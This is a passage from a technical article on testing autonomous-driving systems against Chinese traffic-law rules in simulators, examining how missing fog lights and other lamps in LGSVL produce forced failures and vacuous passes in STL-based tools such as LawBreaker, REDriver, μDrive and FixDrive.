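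1. **Set up the car.** Load a simple map with no other traffic, and give the ego vehicle a Vehicle Control sensor and a CAN-bus sensor. Add a camera a few metres in front of the car, facing back towards it, and another behind. The simulator lets testers place a sensor anywhere relative to the car. Set the time to night, stop the clock and turn the fog off, so that a lamp is easy to see and nothing else in the picture changes.
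2. **Check that commands arrive at all.** Apply some throttle. If the car doesn't move, the fault is in the basic set-up and the lamp tests would be meaningless.
3. **Switch each actuator off, on and off again.** The last step catches a lamp that is permanently on. Hold each setting for several seconds and take more than one picture, because turn signals and hazard flashers blink.
4. **Read three records after every change.** These are the state that the simulator reports, the camera image, and the entry that the test tool writes in the trace.
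5. **Repeat the commands through the bridge.** A short script can send them in the ADS's own message format. If a lamp works when the tester commands it directly but not through the bridge, the fault lies in the message or the bridge.
6. **Change the fog.** Move it from 0 to 1 in steps and save an image from the ego vehicle's own camera each time. This checks the scene and sensor links.

In LGSVL, a script can apply throttle, braking, steering "or other actions" to the ego vehicle without an ADS, according to the SVL Simulator guide. The tester has to find out whether those actions include the lamp in question. The script should also make the simulator reapply the command at every update, or the lamp may go off before the camera records it. The script can save camera images directly, but the CAN-bus sensor's data is available only through the bridge, so the tester needs a small program at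 the other end to receive it, even with no ADS attached.

The combination of results narrows down the fault:

| State reported by the simulator | Camera image | Trace | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes | Changes | Changes | The lamp works |
| Changes | No change | Changes | The car has a switch but no visible lamp |
| Changes | Changes | No change | The test tool isn't recording the lamp |
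| No change | Changes | No change | The lamp works, but the simulator doesn't report it |
| No change | No change | Changes | The test tool is recording the command, not the lamp |
| No change | No change | No change | The command didn't arrive, or the car has no lamp |

If none of the three records changes, the tester can compare the direct command with the one sent through the bridge, which may show where the problem is. If both commands fail, the tester has to read the simulator's code to find out whether the car has the lamp. For the gears, guillermoherreraf in effect did part of this audit. Driving commands worked but the gear command did not, and the reported gear confirmed this.

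The audit can't show whether the ADS recognises fog or decides to use its lamps, so the tester connects the ADS, runs a foggy scenario and records the commands it sends. If the message has a field for "fog light on" but the ADS never sends that command, the fault is in the ADS and is the kind the traffic-law test is meant to find.

The tester should repeat the audit after changing the ADS, the bridge, the simulator or the car model, because the gear bug showed that two copies of the same simulator can behave differently. LG Electronics is unlikely to update its message definitions to match later changes elsewhere. The ROS package index lists its *lgsvl_msgs repository*, which contains the command and status messages for ROS, as unmaintained and last updated in October 2020.

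## Reading a pass or fail when a signal is missing

The on/off audit shows which lamps work, but the test oracle will still return a pass or a fail on a rule about a lamp that doesn't work. A formula needs a value for every variable at every moment. If the simulated car has no fog light, the test tool still has to enter a value for it in the trace, and that value can decide whether the car passes.

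### One drive, opposite verdicts

Suppose the fog is at 0.6 and the ADS sends commands to turn on the fog lights and the hazard flashers, but the simulated car has neither. To calculate a robustness value, let 1 stand for a lamp that is on and 0 for a lamp that is off, and count a lamp as on if its number is above 0.5. This coding is only an illustration and doesn't come from LawBreaker or REDriver. At each moment, the fog rule has the value

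max( 0.5 − fog, min( fogLight − 0.5, warningFlash − 0.5 ) )

and the value for the whole drive is the lowest of these.

The same ADS behavior can pass or fail depending on what the tool enters for the two lamps. If the tool enters 0 for both, the value is the larger of −0.1 and −0.5, so the drive fails with −0.1. If the tool copies the ADS's commands and enters 1 for both, the value is 0.5 and the drive passes.

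The fail is a forced failure. It would have occurred whatever the ADS did, because the lamp values could not change. An ADS with no code for fog lights would also have scored −0.1. The pass can be worth reporting, but only as a result about the ADS's commands, since no lamp came on.

If the fog is reduced to 0.3 and both lamps stay at 0, the value is the larger of 0.2 and −0.5, so the drive passes with 0.2. This is a vacuous pass, meaning the drive passes only because the situation the rule covers never arose. The verdict is correct, since the formula doesn't require fog lights in thin fog, but it doesn't show how the ADS would behave in thick fog.

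The size of the number can also mislead, because it measures how far the fog is above the threshold. A value of −0.1 looks like a near miss, but it becomes −0.4 when the fog is at 0.9, with the fog lights still not working. A tester who ranked these violations by severity would be ranking them by how thick the fog was.

The effect of a stuck variable depends on its place in the rule. If the fog light is stuck at "off", every foggy drive fails. If both sets of lamps are stuck at "on", every drive passes. If the stuck variable is in the rule's condition, the rule never applies, so every drive passes without being tested on it. For example, LGSVL has no railway tracks, so every drive there would pass a rule about stopping at railway crossings.

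### LawBreaker's violations and accidents

LawBreaker's published results probably include a forced failure. LawBreaker reports that Apollo broke 14 laws, each a clause or a whole article, from eight articles of the regulations. Apollo 6.0 broke all 14 and Apollo 5.0 broke 12. Both versions are listed as breaking Article 58, even though the paper notes that Apollo has no interface for fog lights or hazard flashers.

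Without an interface, Apollo couldn't change those two variables. If they stayed "off" throughout the traces, as seems likely, every drive through thick enough fog broke the rule. The result therefore doesn't show whether Apollo would have used the lamps in fog if it could.

The fail verdict may well be right for a real car running Apollo, because a car whose software can't turn on its fog lights will break Article 58 in fog. But a tester can reach this conclusion by reading Apollo's interface, and the simulated drives add no evidence for it.

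LawBreaker also gives a single result for the whole of Article 58, so a real violation of the article's headlight rules could have caused it. However, the table labels the article "warning signal", which suggests that the result concerns the hazard flashers. Separate results for each requirement would have made the cause clear.

Articles 57 and 59 need the same check as Article 58, because REDriver's results table labels all three "Lack support". The three articles account for four of the 14 entries. Even if all four were forced failures, ten would remain, including running red lights, unsafe lane changes and failed overtaking. Those ten involve mainly positions, speeds and traffic lights, which LGSVL models, so LawBreaker's main finding doesn't depend on the lamps.

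Sun and colleagues tick the accident column in their table whenever an accident and a violation of a given law occur in the same trace, although they describe the column as showing accidents due to a violation. One crash can therefore produce a tick for every law the car broke during the drive.

Article 58 has an accident tick for both versions of Apollo, and it would probably have had one whatever caused the crashes, because a single accident in fog with the lamps off was enough. Of the 173 accident cases, 77 involved Apollo 5.0 and 96 involved Apollo 6.0. If half of all test cases had fog of at least 0.5 and fog had no effect on crashes, about 38 of Apollo 5.0's accidents would still have happened in fog with the lamps off.

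A missing lamp is unlikely to have caused a crash in this set-up. Fog lights and flashers help other road users see the car, but LGSVL's background vehicles don't avoid collisions when they follow set waypoints. Apollo didn't need the light either, because it received the true positions of objects. The crashes more likely had causes like one that Sun and colleagues describe, in which Apollo misjudged the distance to a large turning vehicle while overtaking it.

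A tester can check whether the missing fog lamps caused a crash by replaying it several times with the fog set to 0, so that the rule no longer requires the lamps. If the car still crashes, their absence almost certainly wasn't the cause.

Sun and colleagues warn that some violations may be false, for instance because of delays between the simulator and the ADS. They therefore reran each violation and evaluated the rules on exactly the information that Apollo received, so that a late message would not count against it. They also made sure that the computers had enough memory and a good connection. These precautions help against intermittent faults, but not against a missing lamp. The researchers accept that any given problem may still come from the simulator, though they add that finding it can help improve the system as a whole.

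### What a stuck lamp does to a search for violations

A forced failure also distorts an automatic search. LawBreaker works out the different ways of breaking each rule and then looks for a scenario that produces each one. For the fog formula its method gives two ways: at some moment there is fog and the fog lights are off, or there is fog and the flashers are off. With the same illustrative coding, a scenario's score for the first is the highest value that

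min( fog − 0.5, 0.5 − fogLight )

reaches during the drive. A score of zero or more counts as a find.

With the lamp stuck at 0, the second term is always 0.5. The first term can't exceed 0.5, because fog only goes up to 1, so the score is always fog − 0.5. Any scenario that is foggy enough counts as a find, regardless of how the car drives.

The search would also be very short. Each LawBreaker run starts with 20 random scenarios. If the fog setting is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that all 20 are below 0.5 is about one in a million. The tool would therefore record both "violations" before it began improving the scenarios.

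LawBreaker's design limits the effect of false finds, because the tool stops targeting each violation once it has found it and concentrates on the rest. False finds would still inflate the totals. In tests with three scenarios and two versions of Apollo, LawBreaker averaged 16 to 25 of 82 possible violations per run, while random scenario generation averaged 15 to 24. Two false finds would make up 8% to 12% of LawBreaker's totals, but they would hardly affect the comparison, since random generation would produce them just as easily.

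If a lamp is stuck at "on", the second term is always −0.5, so every scenario gets the same score and the search has nothing to improve. The tool never removes this violation from its list and keeps a scenario for it among the candidates for further variation through all 20 generations, but the final results show no violation.

### Checking for vacuous passes and forced failures

Vacuity detection checks for verdicts that don't depend on part of the rule. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) traces the first formal definition to Beatty and Bryant (1994), who dealt with "if … then" rules whose "if" part can never be true in a model of the system. Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos extended the idea to recorded traces in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016).

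Their algorithm takes each "if … then" in a rule and checks whether the condition was false throughout the trace. For the fog rule, it checks

always( fog < 0.5 )

and if this holds, the trace is vacuous. Dokhanchi and colleagues see no point in counting such a trace as a useful test.

The check needs only the variables in the rule's condition, so it works even when the simulator lacks fog lights. The rule must be in its original "if … then" form, because a version rewritten as "no fog, or fog lights on" no longer has a separate condition to check. The check must also be limited to the period the rule covers. If a rule covers only the first 30 seconds of a drive, fog in the fortieth second doesn't make the test useful.

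Dokhanchi and colleagues describe a related method for finding the source of a fail, in which the tester replaces one part of the formula with "true" and evaluates the trace again. If the fog rule passes after the tester replaces *fogLight*, the fog light alone was responsible. If both sets of lamps are missing, replacing only one doesn't change the result because the other is still off, so the tester has to replace both. The method identifies the variable behind the fail, but the tester needs the results of the on/off audit to find out why it had that value.

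A more direct check may already be available to anyone using LawBreaker, which computes its robustness values with the software library RTAMT. As Ničković and Yamaguchi (2020), in *RTAMT*, explain, a tester can declare each variable as an input or an output. For the fog rule, the fog is an input and the lamps are outputs. The library can then calculate two more numbers:

- Input vacuity shows whether the inputs settle the verdict on their own. With fog at 0.3 it is 0.2, so the fog could increase by almost 0.2 before the lamps mattered. With fog at 0.6 it is 0, which means that the drive did test the lamps.
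- Output robustness keeps the fog fixed and measures only the lamps. With fog at 0.6 and both lamps off, it is −0.5 instead of −0.1, and thicker fog doesn't change it. With fog at 0.3 it is plus infinity, because no lamp setting could break the rule.

In a later paper on *RTAMT*, Yamaguchi, Hoxha and Ničković (2025) show the same effect with a system that must grant requests. One violation scores −1 on ordinary robustness and −2 on output robustness. The ordinary value is closer to zero because the easiest way to satisfy the rule would be to weaken the request, which the system under test does not control.

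The tester can also use these declarations to identify a forced failure. If the simulated car has no fog lights, the ADS doesn't control the fog-light variable, so the tester can leave it out of the outputs. Under Ničković and Yamaguchi's definition, the library then treats the lamp as fixed. In fog, the output robustness becomes minus infinity, which means the ADS could not have satisfied the rule whatever it did.

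This check has a weakness when only one set of lamps is missing. Suppose the simulator has working flashers but no fog lights, and the ADS leaves the flashers off in fog. The output robustness is still minus infinity because of the missing fog lights, even though the ADS has made a real mistake with the flashers.

### Entering the lamp as unknown

Three-valued monitoring can separate these cases, because it allows a verdict of "unknown" as well as true and false. Basin, Klaedtke and Zălinescu (2019), in *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams*, developed a version for networks in which messages about a system's behaviour can arrive late or not at all. "And" is false as soon as one part is false, and "or" is true as soon as one part is true, even if the other part is unknown. Applied to the fog rule, this gives:

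- Without fog, the rule is true whatever the lamps are doing.
- In fog, with both lamps unknown, the verdict is unknown.
- In fog, with the flashers off and the fog light unknown, the rule is false, because the flashers alone are enough to break it.
- In fog, with the flashers on and the fog light unknown, the verdict is unknown.

A simulated car with working flashers but no fog lights can therefore fail the rule because of the ADS's own behaviour, but it can never pass it in fog. Basin and colleagues also prove that filling in a missing value later never reverses a true or false verdict. So if someone adds fog lights to the simulator, the tester needs to recheck only the unknown results, provided the rest of the drive would have been the same.

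*Interval Signal Temporal Logic from Natural Inclusion Functions* (Baird, Harapanahalli and Coogan, 2023) does the same for robustness values. The tester enters an unknown variable as a range, which for a lamp is 0 to 1. Each lamp term in the fog rule then ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. With fog at 0.6, the first term is −0.1, so the rule's value lies between −0.1 and 0.5. The verdict is undefined because this range includes both negative and positive values. A verdict is false only if every value in the range is negative, and true only if none is negative.

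The true robustness value always lies within the calculated range, so a true or false verdict holds for every possible value of the unknown variable. The extra computation is often negligible, and the tester can adapt existing STL software by replacing ordinary arithmetic with interval arithmetic. The method needs limits for each unknown variable, which are obvious for a lamp but less obvious for a speed.

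Ranges can also represent uncertainty about the fog. If a setting of 0.55 could correspond to anything from 0.45 to 0.65, and both lamps work but are off, the rule's value lies between −0.15 and 0.05, so the verdict is undefined. Testers should avoid setting the fog to exactly 0.5, because with the lamps off the value is then 0, which Baird and colleagues count as a pass and Sun and colleagues count as a violation.

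Both methods sometimes return "unknown" when the answer is clear. For example, "the lamp is on or the lamp is off" is always true, but if the lamp's state is unknown, both halves are unknown, and so is the combined verdict. The fog rule doesn't have this problem, because each variable appears in it only once.

These methods were designed for missing messages, where the lamp was either on or off and the tester doesn't know which. A simulated car without fog lights is a slightly different case, because the tester knows that none were on. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, defines the verdict by what an observer knows. It is true if the rule must have held given the observations, false if it can't have held, and "?" otherwise. By that standard, a foggy drive in a car known to have no fog lights is a fail.

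That fail is accurate for the simulated car, which has no fog lights. But the tester usually wants to know how the ADS would behave in a car that has them, and in that case the lamp's state is unknown. Whether to record it as unknown therefore depends on what the test is for. The software can't decide that, and it will treat a default value of "off" in the trace as a real observation.

Monitoring tools also use "unknown" for data that have not arrived yet. *mstlo* (2026), a tool for checking STL rules during a run, reports lower and upper limits on the robustness value, which converge as data come in. If the simulator has no fog lamp, they would never converge. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) has a separate verdict for cases that no further observation can settle. Testers should also mark these cases separately in their results, so that nobody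 repeats a foggy drive expecting a clearer answer.

### When to record "undetermined"

"Undetermined" is the right verdict when the set-up can't show whether the ADS would have obeyed the rule. The next table applies this to the fog rule, using the same coding as before. The fourth column shows what happens if the tool records a missing lamp as "off".

| Fog | Fog lights | Hazard flashers | Value with "off" filled in | Value with "unknown" entered | Verdict to record |
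|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Missing | Missing | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.5 | Vacuous pass |
| 0.6 | Missing | Missing | −0.1 | −0.1 to 0.5 | Undetermined |
| 0.6 | Missing | Working, on | −0.1 | −0.1 to 0.5 | Undetermined |
| 0.6 | Missing | Working, off | −0.1 | −0.1 | Fail |
| 0.6 | Working, on | Working, on | 0.5 | 0.5 | Pass |

Three drives have a value of −0.1 in the fourth column, but only one of them is a real fail. The range in the first row is entirely positive, so interval arithmetic alone would report an ordinary pass. This is why a tester needs vacuity detection as well as three-valued verdicts.

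If the ADS sent the right commands to lamps the simulator lacks, the verdict on the rule is still "undetermined", but the tester can report the commands separately. REDriver accepts any planned trajectory that some combination of lamp settings could make lawful, so its check in effect uses only the top of the range.

Compliance can also be undetermined when a drive ends early. *TrafficSignBench* notes that if a car enters the area covered by a sign and then crashes or gets stuck, it is unclear whether the car would have obeyed the sign. The benchmark's main score therefore combines obeying the sign and reaching the destination. This prevents a stranded car from earning credit for compliance, but it also mixes driving failures with rule violations. Recording the crash and marking compliance as "undetermined" keeps the two separate.

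A developer could misuse the verdict to explain away inconvenient fails. To prevent this, the tester should use the audit to list the missing and stuck variables before the drives begin. A fail that involves none of these variables still counts as a fail.

The pass rate must also exclude undetermined results and vacuous passes. Suppose a tester runs 100 drives without working lamps, half of them in fog of 0.5 or more, and the ADS always sends the right commands. The pass rate is 50% if the tool fills in "off" and 100% if it copies the commands. But 50 drives were vacuous and 50 were undetermined, so there is no pass rate to report.

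Averaging a score over time can hide the same problem within a single drive. *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026) bases each rule's score on the fraction of moments in the drive when the car breaks that rule. A car that never uses its fog lights would score 90 out of 100 on a fog-light rule if a tenth of the drive were foggy. The paper acknowledges that a rule which rarely applies "scores high almost automatically", and uses the score only to compare two systems on the same scenarios.

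*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) tests a driving model against rules from the UK Highway Code and averages each rule's score only over the moments when the rule is active. This excludes moments when the model passes only because the rule doesn't apply. But if the simulator lacks a lamp that the rule requires, the model would get the worst possible score, so the tester still has to remove these forced failures first.

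## Judging enforcement results when the simulator ignores commands

A test of an enforcement tool has to show that the tool changed what the car did. If the simulated car ignores a corrected command, the drive fails whether or not the correction was right. Sun and colleagues had this problem with REDriver, and not only on the fog-light rule. They tested the tool on 14 clauses or whole articles of China's regulations that Apollo had broken in LawBreaker's tests. REDriver enforced seven of them. It failed on the other seven, and the results table lists "Lack support" as the reason for each.

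### How REDriver corrects a plan

REDriver is a runtime enforcement tool, meaning that it corrects an ADS's plans and commands while the ADS drives. It changes the messages between Apollo's modules without changing the modules themselves. One part of REDriver corrects the planned trajectory before it reaches the control module, and another corrects the commands that control produces. REDriver aims to raise the robustness value as much as possible while changing the plan as little as possible.

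Sun and colleagues illustrate the method with the red-light rule and a car that plans to end up just past the stop line:

1. REDriver builds a trace from the planned trajectory and from Apollo's predictions about traffic lights, vehicles and pedestrians.
2. It computes the robustness value and compares it with a threshold, which is 10 in this example. A value at or below the threshold triggers a repair even if it is still positive, because the predictions may be wrong.
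3. It finds the first time step at which the value falls below the threshold. The rule applies within 2 metres of the stop line, so the value here is the remaining distance minus 2. It is 42 at the start, then 28.66, 17.17 and, at six seconds, 6.15.
4. It computes a gradient for each variable at that moment, meaning how much the robustness value would change if the variable changed slightly. The distances to the stop line and to the junction each have a gradient of 0.5, and speed has a gradient of almost zero.
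5. It changes the variable with the largest gradient, choosing only among those that the car controls. The size of the change is the shortfall divided by the gradient, (10 − 6.15) / 0.5, or 7.7 metres. REDriver therefore moves the planned position at six seconds back by 7.7 metres, and the value rises to 13.85. Had the value fallen, REDriver would have kept halving the change until it rose.
6. Apollo's control module turns the repaired plan into commands. REDriver checks these against the rule and switches any lamp command that would break it.

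The robustness value depends on minimum and maximum operations, which are hard to differentiate, so REDriver replaces them with smooth approximations in the fourth step.

The repair in step 5 is crude because it moves one point and leaves the rest of the plan unchanged. In the example, the last planned position is still past the stop line. To reach it from the repaired position, the car would have to average 8.3 metres per second over the last two seconds, compared with about 4.5 in the original plan. Sun and colleagues accept this limitation because accounting for such links between variables would mean largely rebuilding Apollo's planner. Apollo also keeps replacing its plan, so REDriver can correct it again. In their experiments, with much lower thresholds, the average repair moved the plan by less than a metre.

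Lamps need different treatment because the plan has no data about them. In step 1, REDriver enters placeholders for them and tries every combination of "on" and "off" to see whether one satisfies the rule. Turning every lamp on always satisfies the fog rule, so the plan check can never find a fault with the fog lights. The whole correction therefore depends on step 6, which switches the commands for both the fog lights and the hazard flashers to "on" in the paper's foggy example.

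### What the experiment measured

Sun and colleagues replayed scenarios in which Apollo 6.0 and 7.0 broke the rules in LGSVL, with and without REDriver, and ran each case 100 times. They counted a rule as enforced if the car passed in more than half of the runs. Without REDriver, Apollo passed in fewer than half of the runs in every case. The threshold is lenient, because a red-light rule would count as enforced even if the car ran the light in 40 of 100 runs.

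The gains below are differences in pass rate, in percentage points. The researchers evaluated closely related clauses together.

| Rule | Gain |
|---|---|
| Green, yellow and red lights (Article 38, three clauses) | 55.83 |
| Lane changes (Article 44) | 30 |
| Speed limit (Article 46, clause 2) | 44 |
| Junctions with traffic lights (Article 51, clauses 4 and 5) | 35 |

Each gain is the best REDriver achieved with any of 13 thresholds from 0 to 1.2. Choosing the best result after the fact makes a tool look somewhat better than it would on new scenarios. To give an idea of how much this matters, the last column shows the average over all 13 thresholds, calculated from the published counts for Apollo 7.0 at three junctions.

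| Junction | Apollo alone, passes per 100 | REDriver at its best threshold | REDriver on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double-lined | 40 | 99 | 88 |
| Single-direction | 18 | 96 | 67 |
| T-junction | 45 | 55 | 46 |

The improvement at the first two junctions is far too large to be luck, but luck may explain the improvement at the T-junction. A difference of ten passes can easily arise by chance in 100 runs, especially when it is the best of 13 attempts. Sun and colleagues attribute the weak result to heavy traffic. Apollo sometimes issued an emergency stop command there, which overrides the planned trajectory that REDriver had repaired. The correction again had no effect, but this time because of Apollo's design rather than a gap in the simulator.

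At the other two junctions, Apollo without REDriver had failed because it was too cautious, stopping at a green light when it had room to go. REDriver got it to drive on, and the average drive at the double-lined junction fell from 71 seconds to about 45.

A correction can also do harm. At the single-direction junction, raising REDriver's threshold from 0.9 to 1.0 cut the passes from 96 to 35 and increased the share of Apollo's plans that REDriver repaired from under 4% to 43%. According to Sun and colleagues, many lawful plans have a robustness value of 1, so the higher threshold made REDriver repair lawful plans too.

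The researchers could see this damage because the simulated car carried out the repaired plans. They had no such check on the lamps.

### The seven entries marked "Lack support"

Sun and colleagues write that missing simulator support is "the only reason" they could not enforce some of the failed laws. They explain the label with one example, the fog lights, and say nothing specific about the other entries. What those entries require makes the explanation more plausible for some than for others:

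| Entry | Requirement about movement | Requirement about lamps or horn |
|---|---|---|
| Article 46, clause 3 | Drive slowly in bad weather | None |
| Article 47 | Overtake on the left and move back at a safe distance | Turn signals, plus headlight flashing or horn |
| Article 51, clause 3 | When turning left, keep to the left of the junction's centre | Turn signals, and low beam at night |
| Article 57, clause 1 | None | Left turn signal |
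| Article 57, clause 2 | None | Right turn signal |
| Article 58 | None | Fog lights and hazard flashers, among others |
| Article 59 | Slow down where the view ahead is poor | Alternating high and low beam at night, and horn |

The best argument for the researchers' reading starts with the right-hand column, where six of the seven entries involve a lamp or the horn. Even a perfectly driven overtaking manoeuvre breaks Article 47 if the turn signal never comes on. Correcting a lamp command is also much easier than correcting a trajectory, since the tool only has to switch one value. REDriver repaired plans well enough to raise the number of passes at one junction from 18 to 96, so it could probably correct lamp commands too.

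The bad-weather speed limit doesn't fit this explanation. LGSVL has fog, and the simulated car responds to braking commands. REDriver also enforced clause 2 of the same article, for which LawBreaker had listed only limited simulator support. Clause 3 must have failed for some other reason, which the paper doesn't give.

A second difficulty is that in LawBreaker, Sun and colleagues had marked all seven entries as fully testable in existing simulators. The two labels can be partly reconciled. A search for violations needs only a recorded state that breaks the rule, such as a lamp stuck at "off", while enforcement also needs a car that can leave that state. But if this reading is right, LawBreaker's label was too generous for the lamp rules, and the reading still doesn't explain the speed limit.

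A single result also doesn't show which requirement was violated when an article covers both movement and lamps. REDriver may have corrected how Apollo overtook and failed only because of the turn signal, or it may have failed at both. Separate formulas for the two requirements would have distinguished these cases.

Only the fog-light entry has a stated cause, but even there the experiment can't show that the correction was sound. If the lamps in the trace stay "off" whatever commands the car receives, a version of REDriver that turns on both the fog lights and the flashers as soon as the fog reaches 0.5 would score 0 out of 100 in fog. So would a version that turns on only the fog lights, and one that does nothing.

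Saved commands could distinguish the three versions. The paper reports that REDriver generated the fog-light command, which counts against the version that does nothing, but it doesn't report in how many runs this happened or how soon after the fog appeared. The delay matters because the formula requires the lamps to be on throughout the fog, from its first moment. The paper also doesn't say how REDriver handles a turn in fog, when Articles 57 and 58 require a turn signal and hazard flashers at the same time, even though many cars use the same bulbs for both.

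Even if the simulator's lamps worked, the formula would miss some faults. It requires lamps in fog but doesn't forbid them in clear weather, so a tool that left all the lamps on permanently would pass. To catch this over-correction, a tester has to add a second rule limiting when the lamps may be on.

The seven failed entries are better recorded as undetermined. REDriver enforced seven of the 14, and the number it could enforce on a car with every feature working is between seven and 14. The paper states that REDriver enforced every case where enforcement was feasible, but its only test of feasibility is the label, which researchers can apply after any kind of failure. An on/off audit before the runs would have provided an independent test.

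### The same rules in later tools

The group could try the rules again when it moved to a different simulator. *μDrive* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) describes a language for telling Apollo how to drive. Each instruction has a trigger, optional conditions, one or more actions and, usually, an event that ends it. One example sets an expected speed of 15 km/h from 100 metres before a junction until the car enters it. The instruction changes the settings of Apollo's planner, whereas REDriver changes the finished plan.

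μDrive is not automatic enforcement. A person writes the instructions and can add others during the drive. The researchers used such live commands where Apollo couldn't recognise the situation for itself, for instance to stop it from entering a congested junction. Their results therefore show what Apollo can do with suitable instructions, and not whether a tool would find those instructions.

Because LG no longer maintained LGSVL, Wang and colleagues adapted LawBreaker to Apollo 9.0 and ran it in Apollo Studio, Baidu's simulation platform, with 20 runs per case. They succeeded on ten of 16 entries, with average improvements of 70% to 100%. The ten are the seven that REDriver had enforced, two new ones on junctions without traffic lights and on congestion, and the bad-weather speed limit. The six failures are the lamp and horn entries from REDriver's list, again labelled "Lack support".

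This result favours the earlier explanation for those six entries, because they still failed after the simulator, the version of Apollo and the correction method had all changed. The μDrive table also labels the overtaking rule "Overtake (signals)", which suggests that the turn signal was the obstacle.

The account of the fog lights is no clearer than before, however. Wang and colleagues report that they generated a command to turn on the fog lights, but "Apollo's vehicle model" ignored it. The passage otherwise closely follows REDriver's explanation about LGSVL. They also write that Apollo has no interfaces for lights and horns, so μDrive's actions for them don't yet work. The two statements seem inconsistent, since the vehicle model could ignore the command only if Apollo could send it. Either way, moving to a newer simulator did not give testers working fog lights.

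The μDrive experiments also revealed a fault in the test oracle. In one scenario, Apollo entered a junction on green, failed to give way to vehicles going straight and crashed. All three traffic-light clauses still had positive robustness values, because LawBreaker's code couldn't check complicated rights of way. The researchers found the violation only by inspecting the drive themselves. REDriver used LawBreaker's checking code too, so some of its passes may be similar failures that the code missed. Passes at the double-lined and single-direction junctions are the most suspect, because REDriver improved results there by making a hesitant car go.

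*FixDrive* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) is designed to automate the writing of μDrive instructions. It starts from the record of a drive that went wrong and uses the robustness value to find two moments, the violation and a near miss shortly before it. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, is given pictures of both moments and the text of the rule, and writes an instruction to prevent a repeat. Analysing a violation takes up to 15 minutes, nearly all of it spent on steps that are needed only once. Each instruction then takes the model less than half a minute and costs about eight cents.

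The researchers kept only four articles, on traffic lights (38), lanes (44), speed limits (46) and congestion (53), and added their own requirements to avoid collisions and finish the journey. They dropped Articles 47, 51, 52, 57, 58 and 59, which included every rule that had failed for lack of support. They don't give a reason. The eight scenarios come from the μDrive work, whose detailed comparison of scenarios already included none about lamps, so the researchers may simply have reused a benchmark that lacked them.

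The paper is still valuable for judging REDriver, because Sun and colleagues ran the older tool again on Apollo 9.0:

| Scenario | Apollo alone | REDriver | FixDrive instructions that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to give way on green, crashes | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| Fails to give way at a stop sign, crashes | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Enters the junction on yellow | 20% | 60% | 45% |
| Enters the junction on red | 0% | 85% | 100% |
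| Stops behind an obstacle in the fast lane | 20% | 100% | 20% |
| Drives too fast in fog or rain | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Enters a congested junction | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Gets stuck behind a stationary vehicle | 0% | 0% | 15% |

The first two columns of figures show the share of runs that passed. The last column shows the share of 20 generated instructions that solved the problem, so it isn't directly comparable with the first two. The paper lists FixDrive's pass rate as 100% throughout, but that figure covers only instructions that had already proved effective.

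REDriver's perfect score in fog and rain supports what its developers had said about the bad-weather speed limit. The method could enforce that limit, so its failure in LGSVL probably came from the set-up. What was missing is unknown, but it may have been weather information, which Apollo doesn't detect and which Wang and colleagues had to supply through an extra interface.

The four zeros are evidence against assuming the same for every failure. None of these scenarios depends on a lamp, and the researchers attribute the zeros to REDriver's reliance on Apollo's predictions. If Apollo wrongly predicts that an approaching vehicle won't be in the way, REDriver can't reverse the decision not to yield. These scenarios are newer, so the zeros don't contradict the 2024 results, but they show that REDriver can fail even when the simulator supports everything it needs. A failed overtaking manoeuvre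 in LGSVL could have had a similar cause.

FixDrive would have trouble with the fog-light rule for another reason. Only some of its instructions work, as few as 15% in one scenario, so a developer generates several and keeps those that pass in simulation. On a simulated car without fog lights, none would pass. The developer would throw away even an instruction that correctly called for fog lights, and might conclude that the language model couldn't solve the problem.

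For rules the simulator does support, the group checked for side effects in a way others could copy. They applied all 22 of FixDrive's instructions to 269 ordinary scenarios supplied with Apollo. The car finished 253 of them, up from 244, and had eight accidents instead of nine.

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for restricting what AI agents may do, from running code to handling household objects, and tests it on cars with FixDrive's benchmark of law-breaking scenarios. It reports 100% compliance in the scenarios tested. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the restrictions, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Because the benchmark has no lamp rules, 100% compliance doesn't show that the car would use its fog lights or obey Chinese traffic law as a whole.

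Newer work on the same regulations has gone back to finding violations. *ROMAN* (2026) tests Apollo 8.0 in CARLA against 81 formulas that describe violations of Chinese traffic rules, and trains its search on 12,800 scenarios generated by LawBreaker. Its developers chose rules that they could translate directly into STL, concentrating on common and significant violations. The fog-light rule would be easy to translate, whether or not the simulated car had fog lights. ROMAN doesn't correct the car's behaviour, so the question of enforcement remains as open as it was after μDrive. REDriver and μDrive both failed to enforce the fog-light rule, and neither FixDrive nor AgentSpec attempted it.

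## Checking whether the features that exist are realistic

Even if someone added working fog lights to LGSVL, the result of testing the fog rule would still depend on whether a fog setting of 0.5 resembles the fog in which drivers must use them. If the ADS has to recognise the fog, its simulated cameras and lidar must also respond to it as real ones would to fog on a road.

### Converting a fog setting into metres

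LGSVL's fog setting has no unit, but laws that set a visibility threshold for fog lights usually give it in metres, as China's Article 81 does for expressways. In Britain, Rule 226 of the Highway Code requires headlights when visibility is seriously reduced, generally when the driver can't see further than 100 metres. Fog lights are optional in those conditions and illegal otherwise. Section 17 of Germany's road traffic regulations allows rear fog lights only when fog cuts visibility to less than 50 metres.

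The British and German rules limit when a driver may use fog lights, whereas the Chinese rule requires them. This changes what a missing lamp does to the results. The German rule could be written as

always( rearFogLight → visibility < 50 )

If the lamp is stuck at "off", every drive passes this rule vacuously. The same lamp fails every foggy drive under the Chinese rule.

To convert a fog setting into metres, a tester needs the fog's extinction coefficient, α, which describes how quickly fog removes light from a beam. The fraction of light that gets through a distance *d* is exp(−α*d*). Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use the standard definition of visibility, the distance at which an object keeps 5% of the contrast it has in clear air. Setting exp(−α*V*) to 0.05 gives

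V = ln(20) / α, or about 3 / α

With α at 0.03 per metre, visibility is 100 metres. The legal thresholds convert as follows:

| Visibility (m) | α (per metre) | What changes below this visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.015 | Chinese expressways: fog lights become compulsory |
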